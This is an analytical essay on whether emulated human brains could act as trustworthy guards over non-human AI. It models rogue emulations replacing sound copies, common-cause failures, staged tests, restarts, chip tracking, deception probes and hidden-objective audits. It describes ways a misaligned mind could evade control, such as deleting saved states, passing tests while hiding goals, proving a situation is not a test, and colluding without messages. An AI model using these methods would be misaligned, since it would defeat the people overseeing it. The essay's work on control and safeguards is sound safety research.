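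Hanson's arguments make it doubtful that competition would produce one superorganism that runs the world. But he accepted that copies of one intensely trained emulation would share values more easily and so could coordinate somewhat better. A government could put a group of such copies in charge of its computers without any competition, so the danger doesn't depend on Shulman being right about evolution.

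### Does human origin make a mind safe?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* claims that a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original. If it ever controlled the world, it would therefore protect that person and try to remove dangers to them. An AI that wants more hardware has no such attachment to anybody. The argument is plausible, but it covers only one person. The essay rejects the idea of "human values" and aims only to align one mind with one other. An emulation serving as a guard might let a million strangers die to save its original. The essay also predicts that the emulation will drift away from its original over time unless it keeps studying what that person wants.

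Defenders of emulation can add that human failings are at least familiar. Banks know that some clerks steal, for example, so they have a second clerk check the books. The memo counters that engineers could design predictable limits into an AI and can already see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain. Human failings are also familiar only in biological humans, who live among others with about the same abilities. *3. Uploading* argues that laws keep people civilised under those conditions, but that police still fail to solve many crimes. Controlling someone who can copy himself and think much faster would require better policing.

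Human cruelty is an obvious problem for anyone who thinks human values are enough. *3. Uploading* distinguishes having human desires from caring about other people's desires, which is rare enough that we have a special word for it, "love". *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) suggests that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. Davidson notes that people fall far short of those standards, while current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's piece, one commenter recalled that people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover is probably better on average.

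Both comparisons are hard to apply to guards, because operators would not choose a guard at random and a guard who seized power would probably be worse than average. Davidson's evidence from current models also has a weakness. Developers train AI to be pleasant, and a misaligned AI that wanted more freedom would have a reason to be pleasant too.

The argument for trusting an emulation because of its human origin is weakest once someone starts to enhance it. Nobody has a theory of which features of a brain its values depend on, so nobody can check that an edit preserves those values. Errors can also accumulate. Suppose the first edit makes a guard slightly less bothered by lying. That guard then helps judge the second edit and sees nothing wrong with making lying a little easier still. The guard's values can keep drifting this way, because each edit seems small to the guard approving it and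 none restores the original values.

A commenter on *3. Uploading* replied that researchers might align an emulated brain better than an unfamiliar neural network, because they could read and change every part of it and neuroscientists already know a lot about brains. The commenter admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something like a person. The proposal also assumes that researchers could identify loyalty from a brain's wiring. For now, human origin seems to be an advantage for an unedited emulation of a decent person, over a few subjective years in tolerable conditions. The most demanding plans, such as those that require centuries of research or large gains in intelligence, would not meet those conditions.

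### What decides a contest between emulations

If a flawed emulation turns against the sound ones and nobody has edited either side, both sides reason about equally well. The result then depends on how many copies each side has, what hardware it controls, which systems it can access and who moves first.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a single emulation could turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers and that humanity would be unlikely to keep up. Sound emulations could keep up if they had as much hardware. A rogue emulation would also need an enormous amount of computing, which a non-human AI might not. The memo estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100-class chips and costs $40,000 an hour to run. Ten hidden copies would use $67 million of computing in a week, which somebody would probably notice.

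Even copying a rogue emulation out of the building would be slow. The memo estimates that an emulation's connections and their current state take up three to five petabytes. Sending four petabytes would take 37 days at ten gigabits a second, which is fast for an office connection. A large data centre could send it in hours, but its owners would be more likely to monitor the traffic. If engineers learned to compress emulations, a rogue one would be much easier to hide.

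A rogue would therefore do better to take over machines that already run emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also thought that publishing emulation software would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous otherwise.

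### One rogue copies itself before anyone notices

Suppose an organisation runs 100 emulated guards, each on its own cluster, and one guard who maintains the others' machines turns rogue. Every day, each rogue deletes one sound guard and replaces it with a copy of itself that pretends to be the deleted guard.

| Days since the first guard turned | Rogues | Sound guards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
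| 3 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 32 | 68 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 |

The rogue doesn't need any new hardware. On day 3, the sound guards still outnumber the rogues by more than eleven to one. If they find out then and can identify the rogues, they can restore all eight machines that day. By day 6, the rogues are a majority. If the guards make decisions by vote, the rogues can then accuse the remaining sound guards of being impostors and have them shut down.

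Access matters more than numbers at the start. If the first rogue could change only its own machine, it would remain one against 99. If the saved states survive, the sound guards can restart the rogue as it was a year earlier, tell it what has happened and ask where it would hide. A competent rogue would therefore try to delete the saved states first.

The sound guards have a good chance of noticing in time if they are different enough from each other. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per day of spotting the takeover, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so on the first day is

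1 − 0.99^99 ≈ 0.63

and by the end of the third day it is about 95%. If they are copies of one person and all overlook the same clues, the chance after three days could be as low as 3%.

### When all the guards share the flaw

Engineers have a simple formula for parts that can fail for a shared reason. Let q be the chance that one guard fails, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all of them. The chance that all n guards fail is roughly

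βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If each guard fails 1% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause | One guard | Two guards | 100 guards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 1% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.90% | 0.90% |

Even when only a tenth of the guards' failures have a common cause, adding a second guard provides nearly all the benefit of adding 99. If the guards are copies of one person, that share could be close to 90%, and then even the second guard adds very little.

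Using several different people helps against personal flaws, such as vanity or a blind spot about money, but not against a mistake in the brain model. According to the memo, people differ mostly in their wiring, while the rules by which neurons learn are much the same for everyone. Developers would probably work out those rules once and use them for every emulation. If they got one wrong, guards copied from a hundred different people would all have the same defect.

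Suppose that defect makes them all lose their caution after ten subjective years, or two calendar years at a speed-up of five. One guard proposes taking permanent control of the country's data centres so that no dangerous AI can ever run there. The other 99 think about it and agree. None of them has lied or secretly copied itself, so a search for a rogue guard would find nothing, and the records show a unanimous decision with sensible-sounding reasons. Only biological people, or emulations built with a different model, would be likely to see that something had gone wrong. By then the guards would already have the hardware and access they needed, and could act before anyone else did.

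## What would keep emulated guards trustworthy?

Operators can check for flaws before the scan, after it and throughout a guard's working life, and they can limit the damage a flawed guard could do. They would need several safeguards because each one addresses only some flaws. Careful selection would not prevent copying errors, and even a perfect copy of a well-chosen person may change over 400 subjective years.

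### Choosing whom to copy

Selection reduces the risk of accurately copying an unsuitable person. The 2018 paper *Uploading Brain into Computer* bases its selection procedure partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts and the Human Genome Project chose its DNA donors. Volunteers would answer advertisements around the world and write a short essay on why they want to be uploaded. They would then take personality tests that are deliberately a bit long and tedious, to put off anyone who isn't serious. The remaining candidates would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This would let the researchers see how the candidates behave in ordinary life and give the candidates time to back out.

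Candidates would have to be between 21 and 65, with no brain injury, no conviction for a violent crime and no diagnosis such as narcissistic or antisocial personality disorder. The ideal candidate would be compassionate, satisfied with life and not very interested in power. The project's staff and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and their colleagues couldn't judge them objectively.

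Some of these criteria would suit a guard badly. The paper recommends someone passive and averse to conflict, but a guard may have to refuse an order or report a friend. An owner might also prefer the wrong people for selfish reasons. A 2016 Econlib commentary on Hanson's book noted that whoever creates emulations will choose which brains to copy and could pick docile people who put up with slavery. A docile guard would obey whoever controlled it, including a thief or a dictator.

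Suppose 1% of candidates would misuse great power, and selection rejects 90% of them along with 20% of everyone else. About one in 800 of the people who pass would still be dangerous. If the operators made 1,000 copies of one person who passed, there would be a one in 800 chance that all the copies were dangerous. The 90% is optimistic, because living in a shared house doesn't show what someone would do with the power to shut down a country's computers.

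The pool of candidates could be small too. The paper recommends that the first upload have experience in AI research. If 10,000 people had that experience, 1% of them agreed to a fatal scan and one in 20 of those passed, the operators would have five people to copy.

### Comparing the emulation with the original

To find copying errors, operators could ask the emulation and the original person the same questions. They would have to collect the person's answers before the scan, because it destroys the brain. The 2018 paper's plan for lifelong care of the person scanned assumes instead that they survive.

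Suppose a candidate answers 400 difficult questions about work and morals twice, a month apart, and gives the same answer 90% of the time. An accurate emulation should also match about 90% of the earlier answers. If it matches only 80%, that is 40 fewer matches than expected, and chance would usually account for about six, so the operators should assume that something went wrong. If it matches 89%, they can't tell a small error from an ordinary change of mind.

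This comparison mostly tests memories and habits from before the scan, so it could miss an error in how the emulation learns. To check for one, researchers could teach the candidate an unfamiliar language before the scan, record weekly progress and then teach the emulation another language of similar difficulty. They would notice if the emulation learned much too slowly or forgot too much. They would also have to frighten both the candidate and the emulation to find out whether frightening experiences leave too weak a trace.

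After a few years, the operators cannot compare an emulation with the original person, because nobody knows what that person would have become. They could instead use a control group of candidates who passed selection but were not emulated. With a speed-up of five, though, the emulation would experience 40 years in the time the control group aged eight.

### Testing one saved state thousands of times

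Operators can restore an emulation to the same saved state and put it through the same situation again with one detail changed. Unlike a job applicant at a second interview, the emulation won't remember the first test. Operators might offer a guard a bribe of a thousand dollars, then a million, then the life of its child, and find out which offer it accepts. Such tests can reveal bad values as well as copying errors.

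Tests can also give a rough limit on how often the guard fails. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, operators can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in 1,000 tests of the same kind. If each test takes one subjective day, a cluster that runs 200 emulations at human speed would finish in 15 days. But the limit applies only to situations like those tested, and a clever AI would look for a situation the tests didn't cover.

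Bradley and Saad describe a demanding version of this method in a story about Emma, an emulation built by a fictional company in 2080. The engineers trick Emma into thinking she has escaped, then give her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again.

Adjusting an emulation until it passes its tests can produce a better liar. Suppose one adjustment in 100 removes Emma's wish to escape, and one in 50 only makes her hide it. If the engineers stop at the first version that passes, there is a two-in-three chance that it still wants to escape. They could reduce this risk by keeping some tests in reserve and discarding any version that fails them, but only if they don't use the results to guide the next adjustment.

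A guard may also suspect that it is in a test. If operators stage 9,999 emergencies for every real one, and the guard can't tell them apart, it should assume that any emergency is probably staged. With p as the chance that the situation is real, a purely calculating guard would betray its operators only if

p × gain if real > (1 − p) × penalty if staged

In this case, the gain from betrayal would have to be 9,999 times as large as the penalty to make betrayal worthwhile. This could deter even a disloyal guard, but it makes a clean record weaker evidence of loyalty, because the guard may behave well only when a test is likely. The threat of being restored to an earlier saved state may also deter very little if operators restore guards every month anyway.

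The possibility of a test stops deterring a guard who has proof that the situation is real. A misaligned AI could supply that proof, for instance by solving a mathematical problem that nobody on the testing team could have solved, which would show the guard that the team hadn't staged the exchange.

### Short terms and what a guard forgets

Restarts limit value drift by returning the guard to a state the operators have already tested. Suppose a guard investigating an AI works for one subjective month, or 160 hours, and the operators then restore it to the saved state they tested. The guard never accumulates more than a month of experience beyond that state, so a change that takes 40 years to build up can't happen. But it begins every month knowing nothing about the investigation.

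Records can replace some of the guard's memory. If each month's work produces notes that take two hours to read, the guard needs 72 hours to catch up after three years, almost half its 160-hour term. After six years and eight months, catching up takes the whole term. The operators could limit the reading to 16 hours, but after ten years that would leave eight minutes for each month of past work.

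Some knowledge can't be passed on in notes. A radiologist who has looked at 10,000 scans can't write down everything that makes one look suspicious, and a guard who has watched an AI for years might develop a similar skill. The restored guard would lack that skill and have to rely on written rules, which the AI could learn to satisfy.

Notes can also carry a change of values from one term to the next. If an AI persuades a guard in its third week that the operators are dangerous, the guard can spend the fourth week writing down the argument for its successor. The successor will probably find it convincing because it has the same mind. Operators could have someone else reduce the notes to plain facts, but this would remove the guard's judgement as well as its attempts to persuade.

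Restarts do less against sudden changes. If the chance of a dangerous change is 1% in each subjective year, as in the last section, the chance of at least one in 400 years of monthly terms is still 98%. The next restart would remove the changed guard within a month, but that is safe only if the guard can't do permanent harm before then. Restarts also preserve any flaw already in the saved state.

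As a compromise, operators could let the guard keep its memories for a year, then test it and, if it passes, use its new state as the next starting point. If the test catches 90% of dangerous changes, the yearly chance of missing one falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of avoiding them all for 400 years rises from about 2% to 67%. This assumes the test stays equally good. A slow change might look harmless every year, so operators should compare the guard with the first saved state as well as with last year's.

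### Guards who check one another

Copies of different people are less likely to share a personal flaw than copies of one person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* considers the possibility that no other controls exist when human emulation becomes possible. The most important task would then be to develop safeguards for humanity, so the first upload should understand AI research and its dangers. A single emulation might behave unexpectedly and badly, so the paper favors uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time. It also recommends doing this research as soon as possible, while a shortage of computing power still limits what an emulation can do.

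The paper favours candidates from many cultures, but mainly so that more people will accept the emulations and the donors will have company. A guard team would need members who differ so that one notices what another overlooks. Two people from different continents who trained in the same laboratory might make the same mistake about an AI. The long stay in a shared house could also create friendships that make team members reluctant to report each other.

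Copies of the same person can conspire without exchanging any messages that a monitor could intercept. If one copy works out that it would join a takeover at noon on Friday, it can infer that the others will too. Guards emulated from different people would usually have to talk first, which gives someone a chance to report them.

Operators can make it riskier for guards to conspire by starting fake conspiracies, so that a guard who receives an invitation can't be sure it is real and has a reason to report it. If half of the guards would then report any invitation, a conspirator who needs three accomplices has only a one in eight chance of recruiting all three. A conspirator who knew its colleagues well enough to approach the right ones would have better odds. Biological people should also help check the guards, in case the brain model used to emulate them is wrong.

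### Dividing authority

Dividing authority among guards limits what a flawed one can do, whatever caused the flaw. Suppose five guards, each emulated from a different person, control whether a data centre is disconnected, and each has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe. If any guard can disconnect it alone, there is a 23% chance that at least one unsafe guard can do so. If three have to agree, the chance that unsafe guards can disconnect it without a safe guard's agreement is about 0.12%. But if all five have to agree, there is again a 23% chance that an unsafe guard can block a necessary shutdown.

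The best rule therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. One guard might be allowed to pause a few computers for an hour, while a permanent deletion would need approval from three guards and two biological people. Operators should also separate the jobs, so that a guard who reads logs can't maintain other guards' machines and the person who stores the saved states can't edit them. The same limits have to apply to the operators, since a dictator with sole control of the guards could choose their tests.

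Approval by biological people is slow and can become a formality. An official who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If the guards have been right the last 5,000 times, the official will probably stop reading carefully. A flawed guard could wait until then to make a dangerous request, or word the request to look routine.

### Using untrustworthy emulations to make better ones

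The safeguards so far assume that operators can wait for a sound emulation. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered what to do if they can't. Ideally, the first emulations in wide use would be stable, loyal and humane, because they could multiply very quickly and create more capable successors. But developers may produce useful emulations before sound ones. Early emulations might be like brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers have gradually altered to work better, often in ways nobody has tried before.

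Competition makes this worse, because a company or state that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't. The longer trustworthy emulations take to develop, the more likely someone is to deploy untrustworthy ones.

Shulman proposed shortening the wait by having the flawed emulations do the research under human supervision. With a hundredfold improvement in hardware, trustworthy emulations could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster, apart from delays such as waiting for other programs to run. Flawed ones would be slower because people would have to check their work and prevent them from escaping or sabotaging the project, but he argued that they could still speed up the research a great deal.

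The result depends mainly on how long the checking takes. If the work would take a human team T years, the emulations think s times faster, and checking takes a fraction c of the time people would need to do the work themselves, then

calendar time = T ÷ s + c × T

For a ten-year project and a hundredfold speed-up:

| Time needed to check the work, compared with doing it | Calendar time |
| --- | --- |
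| None | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 13 months |
| 50% | 5 years and 5 weeks |

If a rival will deploy flawed emulations in two years, the plan succeeds at 10% and fails at 50%. More supervisors would help if they could split the checking.

Supervisors could give the same task to several isolated copies and compare the results, include tasks whose answers they already know, and restart each copy after every task. These methods would work well for the laborious job of tracing neurons through brain images, because a person can check a sample against the images. They would work less well for finding the rules by which neurons learn. Those rules help determine whether an emulation is trustworthy, and a deliberate mistake in them might take decades to show. Copies of one flawed emulation might also make the same deliberate mistake, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that their work is correct.

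### What secure computers would have to guarantee

All these safeguards fail if somebody can steal a guard or secretly change it. A company can't change a guard's past or habits the way it can replace a stolen password. The thief would have a skilled worker who knows the guards' procedures, and could test tricks on the stolen copy until one worked. The company might never find out, because the original file would still be there.

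Changing a guard already on duty could be even worse, because the guard would keep its access and its colleagues' trust. Altering just a few of the brain's 10^15 connections might be enough to make the guard less suspicious of one particular AI.

Eckersley and Sandberg expected emulation to be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the initial number of emulations. They thought the danger depended largely on computer security and that computers can probably be made secure, so they tentatively recommended open research and open-source software. For guards, that would mean publishing the program that runs a brain, so outsiders can check it for hidden controls, while keeping each guard's saved state secret.

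The hardware and software would have to guarantee several things:

- Nobody can read a guard's mind file, even while the guard is running.
- Nobody can alter the guard without the operators finding out.
- Nobody can copy or rewind it without permission.
- The guard can tell whether an order really came from someone with the authority to give it.
- The operators can always stop it.

*Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a way to protect emulated people from anyone who obtains their code, including the hardware's owner. The emulation and a simulated home would run inside a scrambled program that reveals nothing about its workings. A separate tamper-proof chip would stamp incoming messages with consecutive numbers, and the emulation would accept a message only if it had the next number it expected. If a thief restored Monday's copy on Tuesday, the chip's number would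 be higher than the copy expected, so the copy would refuse to run.

This protection is far too slow to use today. Christiano estimated that full scrambling slows a program by a factor of around ten billion. He hoped that faster methods for most of the computation could reduce the factor to two, but thought 10 or 10,000 was also plausible. At a factor of 100, a cluster that could run 200 unprotected guards would run two. The method also can't protect against a flaw in the home's software, or stop an emulation from giving away its own code if somebody persuades it to.

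A chip that stops thieves from rewinding an emulated guard also stops operators from testing and restarting it. Christiano's design lets the emulated person permit a copy, but operators who rely on restarts would need that authority themselves. The authority would then be the most valuable thing to steal, so operators should divide it among several people so that no one could use it alone.

### What the guards might be owed

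In Bradley and Saad's story, engineers treat Emma as a machine under test, but she is probably conscious and at least as intelligent as an adult human. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the engineers may wrong her, and most of the safeguards for emulated guards involve at least one of these.

| Safeguard | What it does to the guard | Possible wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged emergencies | Lies to the guard and may terrify it | Deception, suffering |
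| Correcting a failed test | Changes its beliefs and goals | Brainwashing |
| Restarting | Ends a copy that has its own memories | Destruction |
| Constant monitoring | Leaves it no private thoughts | Surveillance |
| Secure hardware | Prevents it from leaving | Confinement |
| Limits on its abilities | Holds back its development | Stunting |
| Control by operators | Gives it no say over its own treatment | Disenfranchisement |

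The company also creates Emma for its own purposes and doesn't pay her. The engineers might not think of some harms, because her mind has developed in ways no human's has. Flawed early emulations could suffer most. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg gave a talk citing an argument by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared making conscious software to breeding mentally disabled infants for research. That comparison applies directly to Shulman's brain-damaged amnesiacs.

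Defenders could reply that the original person consented. They have a better case with guards than with Emma, whose engineers combined the scans of thousands of volunteers, so no single person had agreed to become her. A guard would remember signing the contract and might still approve of it. But *Uploading Brain into Computer* asks whether a contract binds an emulation that didn't sign it, and whether operators may terminate an emulation that stops believing in the project. One signature would have to cover a thousand copies, some of which might object to the contract a year later. Courts don't let people sell themselves into slavery, and a contract that a guard could never leave would come close to that.

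Bradley and Saad add that consent has to be informed, which is difficult if the safeguards depend on deception. A volunteer could agree to staged emergencies without knowing when they will happen, as bank employees agree to security drills. This doesn't solve the problem for changes to the guard's values, because operators could produce a guard that consents to whatever they did to it.

Another reply is that good experiences could make up for the bad ones. Bradley and Saad answer that owners often wouldn't pay to provide them, just as most meat producers don't for their animals. They also argue that a favour doesn't cancel a wrong, since helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. And giving one copy a pleasant life doesn't compensate another that the operators deleted.

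The most serious defence of mistreating some guards is that a misaligned AI could kill everyone, which would be worse. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such reasoning because people have often used it to justify atrocities against outsiders. If every developer mistreats emulations for fear that a worse rival will succeed first, they also create the race they fear. The defence is stronger when the danger comes from an AI that already exists and no gentler method would work. Even then it resembles an argument for conscription, which suggests that developers should pay the guards and eventually release them, as states do with conscripts.

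*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) treats the vulnerability of emulated minds more as a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. For guards, that could mean an outside inspector who can stop a cruel test, pay that the guards control and a right to resign. Some of these protections would also make the guards safer, since a guard with a legal way out has less reason to rebel, but others would conflict with security, because a guard who resigns takes its knowledge of the defences with it.

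Operators could retire guards instead of deleting them. If 100 guards served monthly terms, they would leave 1,200 retired copies a year, or 12,000 after ten years. Running all 12,000 at a thousandth of human speed would take only as much processing power as 12 working guards, but each copy would experience less than nine hours of life a year. Operators could instead store the copies and run them at normal speed when computing is cheaper. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys such backups, and a promise from the company that made them would not be enough.

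## What tools would emulated guards need against a non-human AI?

Emulated guards would need separate tools for finding unknown data centres, learning what an AI is aiming at, securing the computers around it, and getting the right to cut its power. Being trustworthy, thinking a thousand times faster than a human and running many copies wouldn't be enough for any of these. Several of the tools also depend on factories, laws and inspectors that work at ordinary speed.

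### Tracking chips and training runs

Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC produces almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. An agency could therefore register every new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre that inspectors can visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips would be more reliable than looking for data centres, because many small sites can increasingly work together as one.

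A chip can still move after the sale. Ping-based checks measure how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it and can't be in China. Interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET described a comparison of five kinds of location check. Only pings and physical inspections met his team's standards for accuracy and security. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

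In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that smugglers could disable the pings or route them through other computers. Rerouting lengthens the signal's journey, so it can't make a distant chip look close. But a smuggler who copied the chip's secret key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer the pings in its place. Hoefer's better point is that location doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore might be serving a local bank or training a model for somebody abroad.

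Current export controls have not prevented large-scale chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities detect between 10% and 80% of it. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The smugglers didn't have to get past location checks, so these figures are stronger evidence that chips need tracking than that tracking would fail.

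Registering new chips also doesn't find the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

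Somebody trying to hide can build larger sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100s could run under the sea, but would be so hard to maintain that this would only make sense for a state that cared more about secrecy than cost. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain. Informants may be the best way to find such places. A bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10–30% of the resulting fines.

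Small sites matter more if a dangerous AI takes less computing to train. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations in total. Suppose each H100 achieves 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second. The time a hidden site needs to reach the limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4×10^14)

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
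| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

If the higher limit is safe, inspectors only have to find sites that are hard to hide. The lower limit would be harder to enforce, because hardware in a single shipping container could exceed it in under ten months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the lower limit and would require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s.

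An evader could also spread training across many locations. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for training one model across distant data centres with less communication between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that checks on AI chips would fail if thousands of consumer devices could do the training instead.

At a site they know about, inspectors can check what the chips are doing by measuring power use and network traffic and by requiring the developer to save the model at regular intervals. They then choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the version saved at the start of each, and see whether they get the version saved at the end. If the developer had faked 10% of the intervals, rerunning 44 of them would expose the fraud about 99% of the time, since 0.9^44 ≈ 0.01.

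A finished model can also contain evidence of the chips it was trained on. Training starts from random-looking numbers, and the way software lays them out depends on the chip. According to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, the researcher Will Depue found traces of these numbers in published models and used them to identify the chips. His results matched the hardware that developers had declared for all 24 models he checked. He also found signs of restricted Nvidia chips in six Chinese models. But the method requires a copy of the model, which a secret project wouldn't publish.

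Emulated engineers could design better checks quickly, but installing them would take almost as long as it does now. Avellar uses "near-term" in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* for checks that would take about a year to put in place. Laws can take longer. The Chip Security Act, a bill requiring location checks, was before the US Congress by May 2025. A House committee later passed it (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), but it was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

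Better algorithms would eventually make chip tracking ineffective, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Governments could try to restrict research into such algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking such a rule. Emulations would make those checks harder, since an emulated researcher could work on forbidden algorithms without an office, a salary or any colleagues who might report the work.

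### Reading an AI's internal workings

Guards with access to an AI still have to find out what its goals are. Its answers are weak evidence, because a misaligned AI has a reason to give reassuring ones. Interpretability is the study of how to read the computation behind those answers.

As a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can collect these lists while the model is lying and while it is being honest, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They can also break the lists down into features, which are patterns that appear when the model deals with a particular idea, such as an error in code. To test whether a feature does what they think, they can strengthen or suppress it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

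In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on a version of Meta's Llama model. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. The 30,000 agents in the earlier example would write 10.4 million transcripts a day, so a 1% rate would mean about 104,000 false alarms, and 200 human-speed readers could check only 6,900. Even so, if they read only flagged transcripts, the chance of a deceptive transcript being read would rise from one in 1,500 to about one in 16.

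Interpretability can also uncover a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers had trained the goal into the model deliberately. A goal that arose by accident might not resemble anything in the training data.

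Explaining a model's whole chain of reasoning is slow. Anthropic said it took a few hours of human effort to understand how a model handled even a prompt of a few dozen words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the researchers' method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's researchers also traced how a model adds 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

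This is a good job for emulations, because the work depends on human attention and researchers can do it on a stored copy of the AI. If each attempt took three hours, two hundred human-speed emulations, restarted whenever they got tired, could attempt 1,600 short prompts a day and explain about 400. That would greatly help research, but it is far too slow for monitoring 30,000 agents.

The AI could defeat these methods by using concepts no human has, because researchers can only label a feature if they recognise what it represents. Probes also learn from examples of deception that people thought of, so they may miss other kinds. Retraining an AI until the probe stops raising an alarm may only make it a better liar, and adjusting an emulation until it passes its tests carries the same risk.

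### Proving that software does what it should

Guards would also need computers that an AI can't break into. Testing can't cover every possible attack, but formal verification can if programmers describe exactly what the software must do and then prove mathematically that the code always does it. A small program checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its creators spent about 20 person-years proving that its 8,700 lines of code met their specification. At that rate, verifying ten million lines would take 23,000 person-years, or 115 years for two hundred emulations running at human speed. If computing were cheap enough to run them all a thousand times faster, the work would take only about six weeks, because writing a proof, unlike negotiating a treaty or running a vaccine trial, doesn't require waiting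 for anything outside the computer.

AI may become good at proving programs correct before emulated humans do. In *Verina* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks, Ye and colleagues found that the best general-purpose model proved its programs correct in one attempt less than 5% of the time. AI has become much better at writing proofs since then, judging by the many machine-checked proofs OpenAI published in October 2026. Guards could accept a proof even from an AI they didn't trust, as long as they trusted the checker.

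The specification is the harder part. In *Verina*, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification only about half the time, for small programs with an obvious purpose. "No program may read this file without the key" is easy to state precisely, but "this AI never harms anyone" would require a definition of harm and a model of everything the AI might affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a proof that the AI meets that specification. Its first author, davidad, also had the plan for human emulation. An AI could be proven safe in this way and still cause a disaster through an effect that the world model left out.

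A proof about software also depends on the hardware working as expected. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an attack that changed an AI's answers by altering the memory of the machine running it.

### Assistants, and how to check their work

Guards could use narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, to pick out suspicious logs, shipments or buildings. This would cover some of the reading they don't have time to do. A program that sorts satellite images can't plot an escape, because it has no representation of anything outside the images.

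In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. The systems were faster and cheaper than emulated programmers would be on any of the earlier estimates. But the teams relied on general-purpose language models for much of the work, so the systems depended on AI with broad abilities even though their task was narrow.

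Guards can test an AI assistant's repair or run its proof through a checker, but they can't use either method to verify its opinion that another AI's 300-page plan is harmless.

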